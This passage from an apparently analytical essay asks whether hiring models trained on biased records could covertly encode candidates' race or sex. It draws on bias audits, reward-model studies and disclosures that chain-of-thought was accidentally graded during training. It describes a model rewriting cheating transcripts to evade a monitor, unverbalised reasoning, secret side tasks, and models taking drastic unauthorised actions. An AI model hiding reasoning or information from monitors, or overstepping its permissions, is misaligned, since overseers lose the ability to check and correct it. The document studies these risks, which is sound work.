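The online appendix to *A Discrimination Report Card* lists each firm's contact rates. The table below shows the results of the earlier formulas for the overall average and for four firms with especially large gaps.

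| Records | Contact rates | Gain, right-or-wrong scoring | Same, balanced records | Gain, logarithmic scoring (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | White 25.1%, Black 23.0% | 0 | 0.014 | 0.0004 |
| AutoNation | White 14%, Black 9% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.004 |
| Genuine Parts | White 33%, Black 24% | 0 | 0.06 | 0.007 |
| Builders FirstSource | Men 11%, women 2% | 0 | 0.19 | 0.026 |
| Ascena | Men 21%, women 42% | 0 | 0.12 | 0.037 |

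Training on a strongly biased firm raises the logarithmic gain by a factor of ten to ninety. On balanced records, the protected attribute is worth more at all four firms than the 0.05 for sex in the worked example. But under right-or-wrong scoring on the original records, it is still worth nothing at any of the four, because each firm contacted fewer than half of each group.

The measured rates probably exaggerate the gaps at these firms. Each firm received at most about 1,000 applications, so chance partly explains which firms are at the extremes of the list. Kline and colleagues correct for this by pulling each estimate towards the overall pattern. For Ascena, the owner of the clothing chains Ann Taylor and Loft, the correction lowers the estimated contact rate for women from twice the rate for men to about one and a half times. With the firm's average contact rate held fixed, this lowers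 the logarithmic gain from 0.037 to about 0.016 bits. For Builders FirstSource, the same correction lowers the gain from 0.026 to about 0.009 bits.

Of the 97 firms, only the retailer TJX had measured contact rates for white and Black names on opposite sides of 50%. It contacted 53% of applicants with white names and 49% of those with Black names, which would make ethnicity worth 0.01 under right-or-wrong scoring. But each rate has a standard error of four points, so the true rates may well be on the same side of 50%.

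TJX's rates also fall on either side of 50%, at 48% for men and 55% for women, but the corrected estimate of that gap would put both slightly above 50%. Two more firms, Kohl's and Sherwin-Williams, each have one rate that rounds to 50%. So although many of these firms' records contain label bias, conveying race or sex would not clearly improve scores on any firm's records under plain right-or-wrong scoring.

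Bias may be more concentrated within firms than these averages suggest. Kline and colleagues estimate that at least 7% of the jobs in their experiment discriminated against Black names. If the true figure were exactly 7%, those jobs would need a gap of about 30 points, such as 39% against 9%, to produce the overall average. Ethnicity would then be worth about 0.09 bits at such a job, nearly as much as sex in the worked example. Since 7% is a lower bound, the typical gap at a discriminating job is probably smaller. But a tool trained on the decisions of one heavily biased hiring manager could face much more pressure than one trained on a whole company's records.

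### Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool

The best-known case of a hiring model that learned to use applicants' sex is Amazon's. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) reports that an Amazon team had been building programs to review CVs since 2014. The Reuters report is based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. The tool gave each applicant one to five stars, and by 2015 Amazon had realised that the tool was not rating applicants for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

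Public accounts of Amazon's recruiting tool give few details about its training data. Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) reports, citing Reuters, that the models learned from patterns in CVs submitted over ten years, most of which came from men. Whether this imbalance is enough to explain the discrimination depends on what the models had to predict, although it is often treated as a sufficient explanation.

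If Amazon's models learned to distinguish the applicants it hired from those it rejected, a shortage of women among the applicants would not in itself count against women. Amazon would also have to have hired women at a lower rate than men with similar CVs, which would be label bias. If the models instead learned to favour CVs that resembled past ones, the male majority alone could have produced the bias, without any label bias.

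According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the tool marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in the name of a women's college, and Amazon edited it to treat such terms as neutral. This fix resembles the filter in the screening case. By early 2017, Amazon had abandoned the tool because it could not be sure the tool would not discriminate in other ways.

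Amazon thus had much the same worry as a developer who bans explicit mentions of sex but leaves the reward unchanged. The case does not show that the worry was justified. The reports describe a model that rated CVs, with no sender that could have developed a code, and they do not say that the tool found a substitute after the edit. Bias may not have been the only reason for ending the project. Arab News (2018), which republished the Reuters report under the same title, says that the technology was returning results almost at random. If so, the terms the tool relied on probably did not help it predict much.

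### Human ratings and reward models

When the reward comes from a reward model instead of past hiring decisions, the raters' prejudices matter rather than the recruiters'. Raters usually compare pairs of responses, and the difference between their scores under the reward model represents the log-odds that a rater would choose one response over the other.

This lets us calculate how much an agent could gain from a small prejudice among raters. Suppose the agent can recommend an applicant in either of two styles, one stressing ambition and the other stressing warmth. Raters have no overall preference between the styles, but they choose the one that fits the stereotype for the applicant's sex 52% of the time. The reward model then scores the stereotypical style ln(0.52/0.48) = 0.08 higher. An agent that knows the applicant's sex can always pick that style, while one that doesn't will pick it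 half of the time, so knowing the applicant's sex can raise the agent's average score by 0.04.

If the agent has to infer the applicant's sex from a code that is right with probability r, the code raises its expected reward by 0.04(2r − 1). As with ranking ties, any code better than chance helps. If raters instead preferred the ambitious style for both sexes, but more strongly for men, the agent would do best to use that style for everyone, and knowing an applicant's sex would not increase its reward.

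A biased reward model rewards information about a protected attribute only if the highest-scoring response depends on that attribute. An audit can find serious bias without showing this dependence.

*Rejected Dialects* (2025) examines biases in reward models against African American Language, a group of English varieties spoken mainly by Black Americans. A reward model that gave lower scores to responses in this dialect, whoever the user was, would teach a language model to avoid it with everyone. That could be unfair to speakers of the dialect, but the language model would not need to infer or convey anyone's ethnicity. If the reward model instead preferred, for example, simpler or less helpful answers for users who wrote in the dialect, the highest-scoring answer would depend on a feature that correlates with ethnicity.

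Stereotypes about sex and occupation are closer to the screening case. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports an audit that converted existing tests of social bias into pairs of responses and checked which one a reward model scored higher. Leading open models avoided racial and religious stereotypes but preferred gender and occupational ones. If a reward model gives higher scores when women are described one way and men another, an agent that writes about job candidates can get a higher reward by knowing their sex.

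A reward model that avoids racial stereotypes may still give an agent an incentive to use race. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, the models that avoided stereotypes most strongly preferred irrelevant responses to coherent stereotypical ones. If a description counts as stereotypical for one group but unobjectionable for another, the best response under a model that penalises stereotypes depends on the group. V(A) would then be positive whether the model rewards stereotypes or penalises them, since an agent can use the attribute to match a stereotype or to avoid one.

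The same audit found that overall bias scores hid some of these preferences, because biases in opposite directions cancelled out. The average sex gap across US employers had the same problem, and the remedy is again to look at categories separately. Developers also cannot count on a generally better reward model to be less biased, because a model's rank on standard benchmarks did not predict its gender or occupational bias.

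Some researchers have studied how such preferences get from raters into the reward model. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025), a study of social bias in video generation, analysed gender and ethnicity biases in human preference data and then examined image reward models trained on such data. To test whether the reward models favoured certain groups, it compared their scores for generated pictures of people doing everyday things such as baking, with the person's gender and ethnicity varied systematically. Such a preference could lead an image generator to depict the favoured groups more often, but as with a general dislike of a dialect, the generator would not need to pass on a fact about any real person.

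To test for the incentive in the screening case, researchers would have to check whether the preferred response changes with the person it concerns. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) tested seven open reward models with four data sets. One data set, PRISM, contains more than 27,000 conversations between people and language models. It records the speakers' feedback alongside their age, gender, religion and other characteristics, so researchers could use it to study a related question, whether different groups of users prefer different responses. Another data set, BBQ, has more than 31,000 question-answer pairs for testing bias along nine characteristics, including gender, race and nationality.

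These audits show that reward models can be sensitive to protected characteristics, but they do not measure how often real training rewards an agent for conveying one. They also mostly cover open reward models, and many commercial developers keep theirs private. *Rejected Dialects* points out that little is known about who produced the ratings in most reward data sets, so a developer may be unable to tell whose prejudices a data set contains, even when the data is open.

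## What hiring models reveal about candidates in summaries and decisions

Suppose a company trains a sender and receiver on biased hiring records, then finds that the sender describes men and women differently. The reward may have caused this, or the model may have done it before this training began. The company needs to know how much ordinary language models reveal about candidates without being rewarded for it to tell which. Researchers have measured this mostly by giving models the same CV under different names.

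### Changing the name on a CV

Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, studied a two-stage hiring pipeline. A ranking model compares each CV with a job advertisement and keeps the closest matches, then a language model summarises those CVs for recruiters. The researchers based this design on interviews with companies that use language models for hiring, and tested the two stages separately.

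The researchers started with CVs without names and added first names typical of Black women, white women, Black men or white men, always with the surname Williams. Six language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, summarised every version. The researchers scored each summary on five properties that might influence a recruiter: how easy it is to read, how long it takes to read, how positive its language is, how subjective its language is, and how favourably it presents the candidate. They then used paired t-tests to check whether the average score changed when the name suggested a different race or sex.

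The average changed significantly with race in up to about 20% of tests, and with sex in up to about 3%. These are shares of tests, not of candidates, although Seshadri and colleagues at one point write as if a fifth of candidates could come across worse. With the 525 CVs behind their main results, an average difference of only about 0.09 standard deviations is enough to make a test statistically significant, before correcting for the number of tests. Someone who used a difference of that size to guess a candidate's race would be right about 52% of the time.

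Some of the difference may also come from the names themselves, because the prompt did not tell the models to leave the name out of the summary, and the reading time and reading ease measures depend on word length.

The four ranking models were far more sensitive to names. They are embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar numbers. On average, 45.75% of the top five candidates dropped out of the top five after their names were changed to suggest a different race or sex.

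But Seshadri and colleagues caution that swapping names within the same group moved the rankings about as much. Adding typos or replacing line breaks with spaces usually mattered less than changing names, but with one model, mistral-embed, the line-break change alone removed 73% of the top five. Much of the 45.75% therefore seems to reflect general instability rather than a response to race or sex.

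Comparing the two directions of a name swap gives better evidence of bias, because general instability should affect both about equally. With mistral-embed, changing men's names to women's removed 63% of the top five, while changing women's names to men's removed 28%. The other three models were more sensitive to changes from women's names to men's, so the ranking models did not all have the same preference.

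### When a second model reads the summary

*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the screening case, because one model writes a summary and another judges the candidate from it. Four models wrote nearly a million summaries of synthetic CVs with names that suggested eight combinations of race and sex. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth about how well the candidate suited the job. The models had instructions to leave out sensitive attributes and refer to every candidate neutrally. Of the summaries, 99.6% omitted the first name, and none contained a gendered pronoun.

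A filter for explicit mentions would have found very little in these summaries. The facts stayed largely the same under every name. The fourth sentence varied more, particularly in agency, or how much it presented the candidate as someone who takes initiative. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct once mentioned the ability to direct staff when the applicant had an Asian woman's name, and staff management when the same applicant had a Black man's name. An automated classifier gave these sentences agency scores of 0.08 and 0.90 respectively, although a human reader might notice little difference.

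To separate the effect of names from chance, Nghiem and colleagues ran every prompt twice with the same name. Large differences in wording were more common between names than between repeat runs in the three open models, but hardly more common in GPT-4o-mini. Even so, 72% to 88% of the large differences between names occurred where repeat runs with the same name also differed a lot.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini and a Gemma model rate each candidate's fit from 1 to 10. When the models read the CV, they consistently scored some groups higher than others. When they read only the fourth sentence of a summary, these group differences nearly disappeared, but an individual candidate's score depended more on the name. The table shows how often the eight versions of a CV received scores at least two points apart.

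| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The CV | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Only the fourth sentence | 14.0% | 20.6% |
| The whole summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |

The factual sentences largely cancelled the effect, except in the tenth of cases where the fourth sentence varied most in agency. In those cases, scores based on the whole summary differed by at least two points 15.2% of the time, compared with 7.2% for scores based on the CV.

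These results are the best evidence so far on two of the four tests for incidental steganography, whether the message carries the attribute and whether the receiver uses it. The wording changes with the name even when the facts stay the same, and the judge's score changes with the wording. But a receiver can learn a candidate's sex from a summary only if the wording varies predictably with sex, and Nghiem and colleagues found no consistent direction in that variation.

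Averages over many jobs could hide a predictable pattern, though. Suppose a model presented women as taking more initiative than men in applications for nursing jobs, and less in applications for engineering jobs. The differences would cancel out in the average, but a receiver with access to the job title could still use them to infer the candidate's sex.

### Decisions and the reasons given for them

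A model that both reads a CV and makes the decision doesn't need to communicate the candidate's race or sex to another model, but its decision can still depend on them. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real CVs from IT workers, changed the names and pronouns, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

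With short prompts, these instructions kept gaps between groups close to zero. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some prompts, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates then reached up to 12 percentage points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. The culture text for Meta included passages about diversity, but removing them left gaps of similar size.

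Small changes to the prompt had effects that would be hard to predict. When Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o answered only yes or no about jobs at Meta, they favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points. Asking for brief reasoning before the answer removed this gap, but also telling the models to be highly selective brought it back.

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' stated reasons for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found none that mentioned race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning on 63 CVs where changing the name and pronoun reversed the decision, and found no mention there either. In one pair with identical CVs, the model recommended interviewing Tamika Williams and said her technical skills from government work were transferable. It rejected Todd Baker and gave as one reason that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

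An overseer who reads these reasons would miss the influence of race, so the results meet the fourth test. But they look like unfaithful reasoning rather than steganography, because nothing suggests that the wording of the reasons encodes the candidate's race.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such influences. One language model proposes attributes that might affect decisions, and the system creates two versions of each application that differ in one of those attributes. If the attribute shifts decisions, another model checks whether the stated reasons cite it. The researchers count a bias as unverbalised when the reasons cite the attribute in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

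Five of the seven models had an unverbalised bias in favour of women in hiring, and five had one in favour of candidates with Black-sounding names, with gaps of about 3 to 5 points. Arcuschin and colleagues used CVs from Karvonen and Marks but found smaller gaps, which they attribute partly to the models reasoning before they answered. Their conservative statistical tests would also have missed weak effects.

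Models differed greatly in how openly they discussed race. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. A penalty for such mentions would therefore require a much larger change in Grok 4.1 Fast's behavior. If GPT-4.1 rarely mentioned race after training with the penalty, that would be little evidence that the penalty had an effect, because the model already rarely did so without it.

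Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the automated check does not catch reasons that use a proxy, such as an activity associated with one group. This matters for codes because, if a model learned to cite such an activity whenever the candidate was a woman, the check would record an unverbalised bias but would not detect that the text revealed her sex.

### Editing the model's internal representation

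Instructions against bias had failed in realistic prompts, so Karvonen and Marks tried editing the activations of four open models. Using a separate set of synthetic examples, they compared the average activations for white and Black people, and for men and women. The difference between two group averages, after rescaling, gives a direction along which the model represents race or sex. They then moved each activation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction:

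v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. The researchers made this change for both race and sex, at every token in every layer. The model then processes each candidate as if they were halfway between the two groups along these directions.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 points in all. It also worked when the CV had no name but listed an alumni group at a college. Without the edit, models favoured candidates affiliated with two historically Black institutions, Howard University and Morehouse College, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. The researchers had found the race direction without using colleges, so the edit's success here suggests that the models were inferring race from the college rather than just rating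 some colleges more highly.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. It also raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B accepted in realistic prompts from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that doesn't seem enough to explain a rise of 13.5 points. Raising the less favoured group to the level of the favoured one increases the overall acceptance rate by only half the gap, so even gaps of 12 points for both race and sex would account for a rise of about 12 points.

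An edit like this could in principle prevent a code, since a sender can't encode a candidate's sex without a usable representation of it. Karvonen and Marks tested the edit on interview decisions, but not on summaries or during RL. Internal representations can also drift during RL, as they did in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, so a direction that represents sex before training might not do so afterwards.

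### Gaps in newer models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the name test on 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They matched fictitious candidates with about 6,000 real job advertisements and asked each model to decide in one word whether to call the candidate. The table compares the oldest model with the four released in 2026. A positive gap favours white or male candidates. The last column, calculated from their counts, shows how often two candidates who were identical except for having a white or Black name received different decisions.

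| Model | White minus Black (points) | Men minus women (points) | Different decisions by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 | 2.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white candidates by almost exactly the average gap that Kline and colleagues found among large US employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white candidates, and none of the 12 that Gao and colleagues also tested for sex significantly favoured men. Most had small gaps in the opposite direction, and for GPT-5.4-mini neither gap differed clearly from zero. The panel has only one model from 2023, which weakens the evidence for a change between generations.

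Names can affect decisions even when the average gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini treated 7.4% of the white and Black pairs differently, but nearly half of the differences favoured white candidates, so they almost cancelled out. This resembles the unstable scores that Nghiem and colleagues found. Gao and colleagues did not compare names within the same group, so any change of name, even within a group, might have reversed about as many decisions.

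The short prompts Gao and colleagues used may also understate the gaps. They included the job title, company, location and date, but no text about the company's culture and no instruction to be selective. Karvonen and Marks found that adding such text and instructions produced large gaps in models that had seemed fair.

Not every recent audit shows this pattern. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four models on 210 CVs and found little or no bias from names that suggested race, ethnicity or Indian caste. A test with so few CVs might miss gaps of a point or two.

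*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports contrary evidence. In its audit, six open models gave women lower scores when the job advertisement used assertive language, and gave non-white candidates lower scores when the advertisement used coded exclusionary language. But explicit labels for the candidate's demographic group were the main cause, so the result may not apply to CVs where only a name suggests the group.

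Removing names does not guarantee equal outcomes either. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared general language models with a product of their employer, the hiring software company Eightfold, on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. Names and other personal details were redacted. GPT-4o gave passing scores to 76.6% of Asian candidates, 68.5% of white candidates and 65.9% of Black candidates.

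The gap between white and Black candidates is in the opposite direction from the gap in most recent name tests, but the two results are compatible. Name tests use matched CVs, while Anzenberg and colleagues used real applicants' CVs, which may differ in qualifications or contain details that indicate race, such as colleges. They therefore measured a difference in outcomes, which does not show that the model inferred or used anyone's race.

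### Separating the effect of training from earlier habits

None of these audits trained a model on a hiring reward, so they cannot show that a reward selected the hidden signal, which is the remaining test. Earlier training may still have caused some of the gaps. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to align models with human values first pushed the models towards favouring minority candidates, then towards neutrality. If so, the gaps would be a product of training, but they would not be a code, because no receiver had to learn anything from a message.

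Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained with RL, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a related model without that training, on loan applications. Their system found the same number of unverbalised biases in each, and it discarded almost the same share of candidate attributes because they appeared in the models' explanations. RL on reasoning tasks did not make the explanations noticeably more or less complete, but the comparison did not test the effect of a penalty for mentioning race or sex.

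If a company audits its own agents before and after training, the direction of a gap between men and women can help explain where the gap came from. Recent models tend to favour women slightly, while training on records biased against women rewards predictions that fewer of them were hired. If a model's decisions turn against women during that training, a bias it already had is an unlikely explanation.

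In summaries, the direction of a difference is much less informative, because a code can use any difference in wording, including a flattering one. Suppose a sender already describes women as slightly warmer than men. A receiver trained on records biased against women could learn to predict rejection from warmth, and RL could then strengthen the difference in the sender's descriptions. In Fabien Roger's film-review experiment, RL similarly amplified the use of colour words after fine-tuning had introduced them.

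A company therefore can't treat the existing differences only as background to subtract. A code may also develop from them, though they are a weak starting point. In the worked example, a cue that matches a candidate's sex 52% of the time would be worth nothing under right-or-wrong scoring and about 0.0002 bits under logarithmic scoring.

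## How often overseers' penalties reach the reward in real training

When records are biased, agents can earn reward by conveying a protected attribute, but they gain nothing by disguising it unless an overseer's judgement of their text also affects training. Developers seldom publish how they calculate rewards, so outsiders can't count how often such judgements affect training. The best public evidence comes from disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and 2026 that they had graded models' chains of thought in some of their training, mostly by mistake.

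### Different rules for outputs and reasoning

Training often penalises what a model writes in its final output, but developers try not to grade the CoT before it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on reading models' reasoning for safety, relies on this difference. A CoT may contain information that "outputs are explicitly rewarded against displaying", such as an intention to misbehave. A monitor that reads the CoT can then flag the response for the developer to block, replace or review more closely.

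Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview states that the company's rule is not to train its models against monitors that read their CoT or activations, with two exceptions. One was a technical error that let graders see the CoT. The other was supervised fine-tuning on transcripts from earlier models, chosen partly by filters that could read the CoT. Like training on drafts that passed a filter, this involves no explicit penalty but still favours text that the filter accepts.

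An experiment in the same document suggests what could happen without the rule. Anthropic took transcripts of cheating that its training monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be harder to detect. After one attempt, detection rates fell by 1% to 60%, but the monitor would still have reported every type of cheating as a severe issue. Anthropic then gave the model up to ten rounds, with five variants in each and access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds. About 40% of the types of cheating then fell below the threshold for a severe issue.

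Anthropic considers the second version unrealistically adversarial because the company does not train against this monitor. Training against it would give the model far more than 50 attempts, but only a score for each one, without an explanation. The experiment also explicitly asked for concealment, so it measures how quickly an overseer's feedback can teach evasion to a model that is trying to evade.

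### Graders that saw the reasoning by mistake

The technical error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's RL episodes, where an episode is one attempt at a training task. In those episodes, the code that calculated the reward had access to the CoT and in some cases passed it to a reward model. Anthropic traced the error to three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

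It was not Anthropic's first such incident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by an AI safety organisation, describes two others. A separate error exposed the CoT in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, concentrated near the end of training. The other involved Claude Opus 4 and seems to have come from unclear priorities at the company about whether to avoid grading the CoT at all.

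The Opus 4 case comes closest to a real penalty on forbidden content. In its pilot report on that model's sabotage risk, Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that training had applied some pressure that "likely disincentivized these models from revealing harmful information" in their reasoning (quoted in the forum post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*). For the later errors, Anthropic reports only that graders could see the text, without saying which statements they punished, if any.

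Anthropic later found more leaks. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's August 2026 estimates, which cover several newer models. It also includes Anthropic's admission that the company had more than once believed it had removed almost every source of leakage and then found others.

OpenAI also accidentally gave some of its graders access to the CoT. These graders are language models that read a transcript and give it a score that feeds into the reward. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses OpenAI's disclosure of the problem, which OpenAI shared with Redwood before publishing it. OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of trajectories (complete transcripts of a training attempt) for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the problem also affected GPT-5.4 Instant. OpenAI found the problem by building a system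 that automatically detects graded CoTs and running it on past training. Redwood had not known about it earlier, and had praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding this mistake in a critique of Anthropic.

The table gives the published estimates. The last column, calculated from them, shows the probability that a random check of 100 training samples would have included at least one with an exposed CoT.

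| Model | Share of training samples with exposed CoT | Chance that 100 random samples include one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's figures as lower bounds, but the August figure of 5.1% for Mythos Preview is below the 8% Anthropic gave in April. The August figure counts exposed episodes that Anthropic trained on, which may explain part of the difference. Redwood's review also applies the 8% to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic's April document gives that share only for Mythos Preview. The later estimate for Opus 4.6 is far smaller.

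Redwood argues that checking 100 random samples would probably have exposed the Mythos error, if the checker knew what to look for. The table supports this for Mythos Preview but not for Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.8, where such a check would more likely have found nothing. For rare errors, Redwood suggests an automated test that changes only the CoT in a transcript and checks whether the reward changes. This test could run on very many samples, and it would also show whether what the grader is shown affects its score.

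### When a grader can see the text but may ignore it

A grader that can read the CoT creates pressure to hide something only if the grader gives lower scores when the CoT mentions it. A grader judging whether a program works might read the model's remarks about the task without letting them affect the score.

According to Redwood's review, OpenAI looked for such an effect by first comparing scores from graders with and without access to the CoT. These disagreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly. OpenAI then tracked a monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant during the affected parts of training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the score. OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

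The repeated run is the most valuable part of this evidence because this kind of comparison can separate the effect of a penalty from drift and earlier habits. The stable score is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) had already reported that RL at its current scale did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully, so we would expect a stable score if the accidental grading did nothing. But an average over many tasks can also stay level while models stop mentioning one particular thing. OpenAI has released many of the tests, so other developers can make the same measurement on their own models, and it has added results to older system cards, including the one for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

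Redwood agrees with most of OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer estimates that the evidence removes 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models that news of the graded CoTs would otherwise have caused. The reviewer also gives a tentative 3% probability that the grading taught the models to suppress mentions of worrying things, such as power-seeking goals. Both numbers are one person's judgement rather than the result of a formal calculation.

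### How a tiny average effect could silence a rare statement

The remaining concern is that a small average effect could come from the grader penalizing only a few trajectories. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, the CoT mentions a goal the developers would not want, and the grader scores those trajectories lower but ignores the CoT in all the others. The average effect on the grader across all affected trajectories would be tiny, but each mention of the goal would lower the reward, so training would give the model a clear signal to stop mentioning it.

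OpenAI's comparison of graders would probably miss this. Redwood thinks that two graders without access to the CoT might disagree 3% of the time because of small differences in their instructions. An additional 0.1 percentage points would be hard to distinguish from that variation. Researchers comparing the two disagreement rates on separate samples would need about 58,000 transcripts in each for the difference to equal one standard error. They could easily detect the same effect by scoring a few dozen transcripts that contain the statement, then scoring them again with it removed.

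The affected share of the whole training run would be 1.5% of 0.1%, or 15 trajectories in a million. (The figure in Redwood's review is ten times higher, which appears to be a slip.) That could still be a large number of trajectories, since Redwood suggests that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If we assume that the average trajectory was 10,000 tokens long, the grader would have punished the statement about 15,000 times. By comparison, Ryan Greenblatt's experiment with users' ages used 500 selected answers in each round.

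The grader may also react weakly to many different things in the CoT. For example, the CoT might change the score by one point out of ten in 1% of cases and otherwise have little effect. Redwood expects that a dangerous effect of this kind would show up in the monitorability score. To judge how much a weak influence matters, Redwood's reviewer assumes that its effect on training is proportional to its size. If the CoT accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variation in the reward, training on a given number of trajectories should change the CoT about as much as training on one ten-thousandth as many with a reward based entirely on the CoT. The reviewer knows of no strong evidence against this assumption but thinks the companies running such training probably understand the matter better.

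OpenAI's strongest reply comes from separate experiments in which it deliberately graded the CoT. All but one used more affected samples than any released model had, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change substantially. Redwood finds this compelling for those properties, which included how confident the reasoning sounds. But RL may change different features of the text at different speeds, and OpenAI did not test whether a model stops making a rare admission. Testing this would require a model that occasionally makes the admission before training and a grader that punishes it.

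This evidence is more reassuring to readers who trust OpenAI. OpenAI's staff told Redwood they considered the first scenario unlikely, but could not share their reasons. The staff may have read enough transcripts to know that the models never mentioned such goals. OpenAI also added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing. Even so, Redwood writes that the post would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had selected its evidence to look good.

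### Why rare penalties favour silence over a code

In Redwood's scenario, the best response to the grader is to leave the statement out. A statement about a model's own goals usually doesn't help with the task, so its value, in the terms used for the screening case, is zero, and even a very small penalty makes omitting it better than including it openly. Encoding it has no advantage over omitting it because no later step needs the information.

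The result is different when a candidate's sex improves the prediction. In the worked example with the biased recruiters, the sender states sex only for qualified women, who are a quarter of all candidates, and each mention the filter catches incurs a penalty of 0.3. If an error like Anthropic's exposed only a random 8% of summaries to the filter, the average penalty would be 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.006. Open mention would then yield 0.769, compared with 0.725 for silence and 0.750 for a code that matches the candidate's sex 90% of the time and never gets caught. The code would yield more than open mention only if the filter saw more than a third of the summaries.

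A flawless code would still score 0.006 higher than open mention, but any code is likely to be unreliable early in training. At the published exposure rates, accidental grading is therefore much more likely to remove unnecessary admissions than to produce a code for something useful.

That conclusion depends on the exposed samples being a random selection. Anthropic's error affected three kinds of task, and the company does not report what share of the episodes of each kind had an exposed CoT. If the share was high, a model would face nearly the full penalty in those tasks and could learn to write differently there while still writing openly everywhere else. One of the three was office work, the category that would most naturally include a job-screening task.

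The evidence on Mythos Preview fits suppression or better control of wording more readily than a code. In April, Anthropic reported results from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without giving it away. On transcripts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% in earlier models to about 3.8% in Mythos Preview. Anthropic was uncertain whether the exposed CoTs had contributed. By Mowshowitz's account of the August report, the company had come to believe that the exposure substantially damaged the model's monitorability and that these results reflected the damage, though it saw no evidence of less faithful reasoning.

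Without a second training run in which graders couldn't see the CoT, it is hard to separate the effect of the error from the effect of greater capability. Anthropic describes the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as larger than those between previous releases, and a more capable model might keep secrets better anyway. To test for one sign of a code, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model solved the problems just as well, so its performance on them did not depend on the exact wording. The result does not cover office work, or information short enough to be conveyed by the choice of what to mention, since a paraphrase would preserve that choice.

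In its critique of Anthropic, Redwood says it expects training against the CoT mostly to make a model leave out reasoning that it doesn't need to write down, without making it much better at doing necessary reasoning invisibly. This matches Baker and colleagues' coding agent, which stopped stating plans that it hardly needed to write.

### Penalties on finished text

The rule against grading the CoT gives a screening system little protection, because the sender's summary is its final output and penalties on outputs are routine. A company could follow the rule and still deduct reward for every summary that mentions a candidate's sex.

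Anthropic added such penalties on behaviour to Mythos Preview's training after the model sometimes took drastic steps to get around obstacles during early internal use. The new RL environments elicit and penalise four kinds of behaviour: gaining access rights the model should not have, destructive clean-up, destructive workarounds, and expanding a task beyond what the user asked for. In some of these environments, the transcript begins with the bad behaviour already in place, and the model has to admit what went wrong and avoid making it worse.

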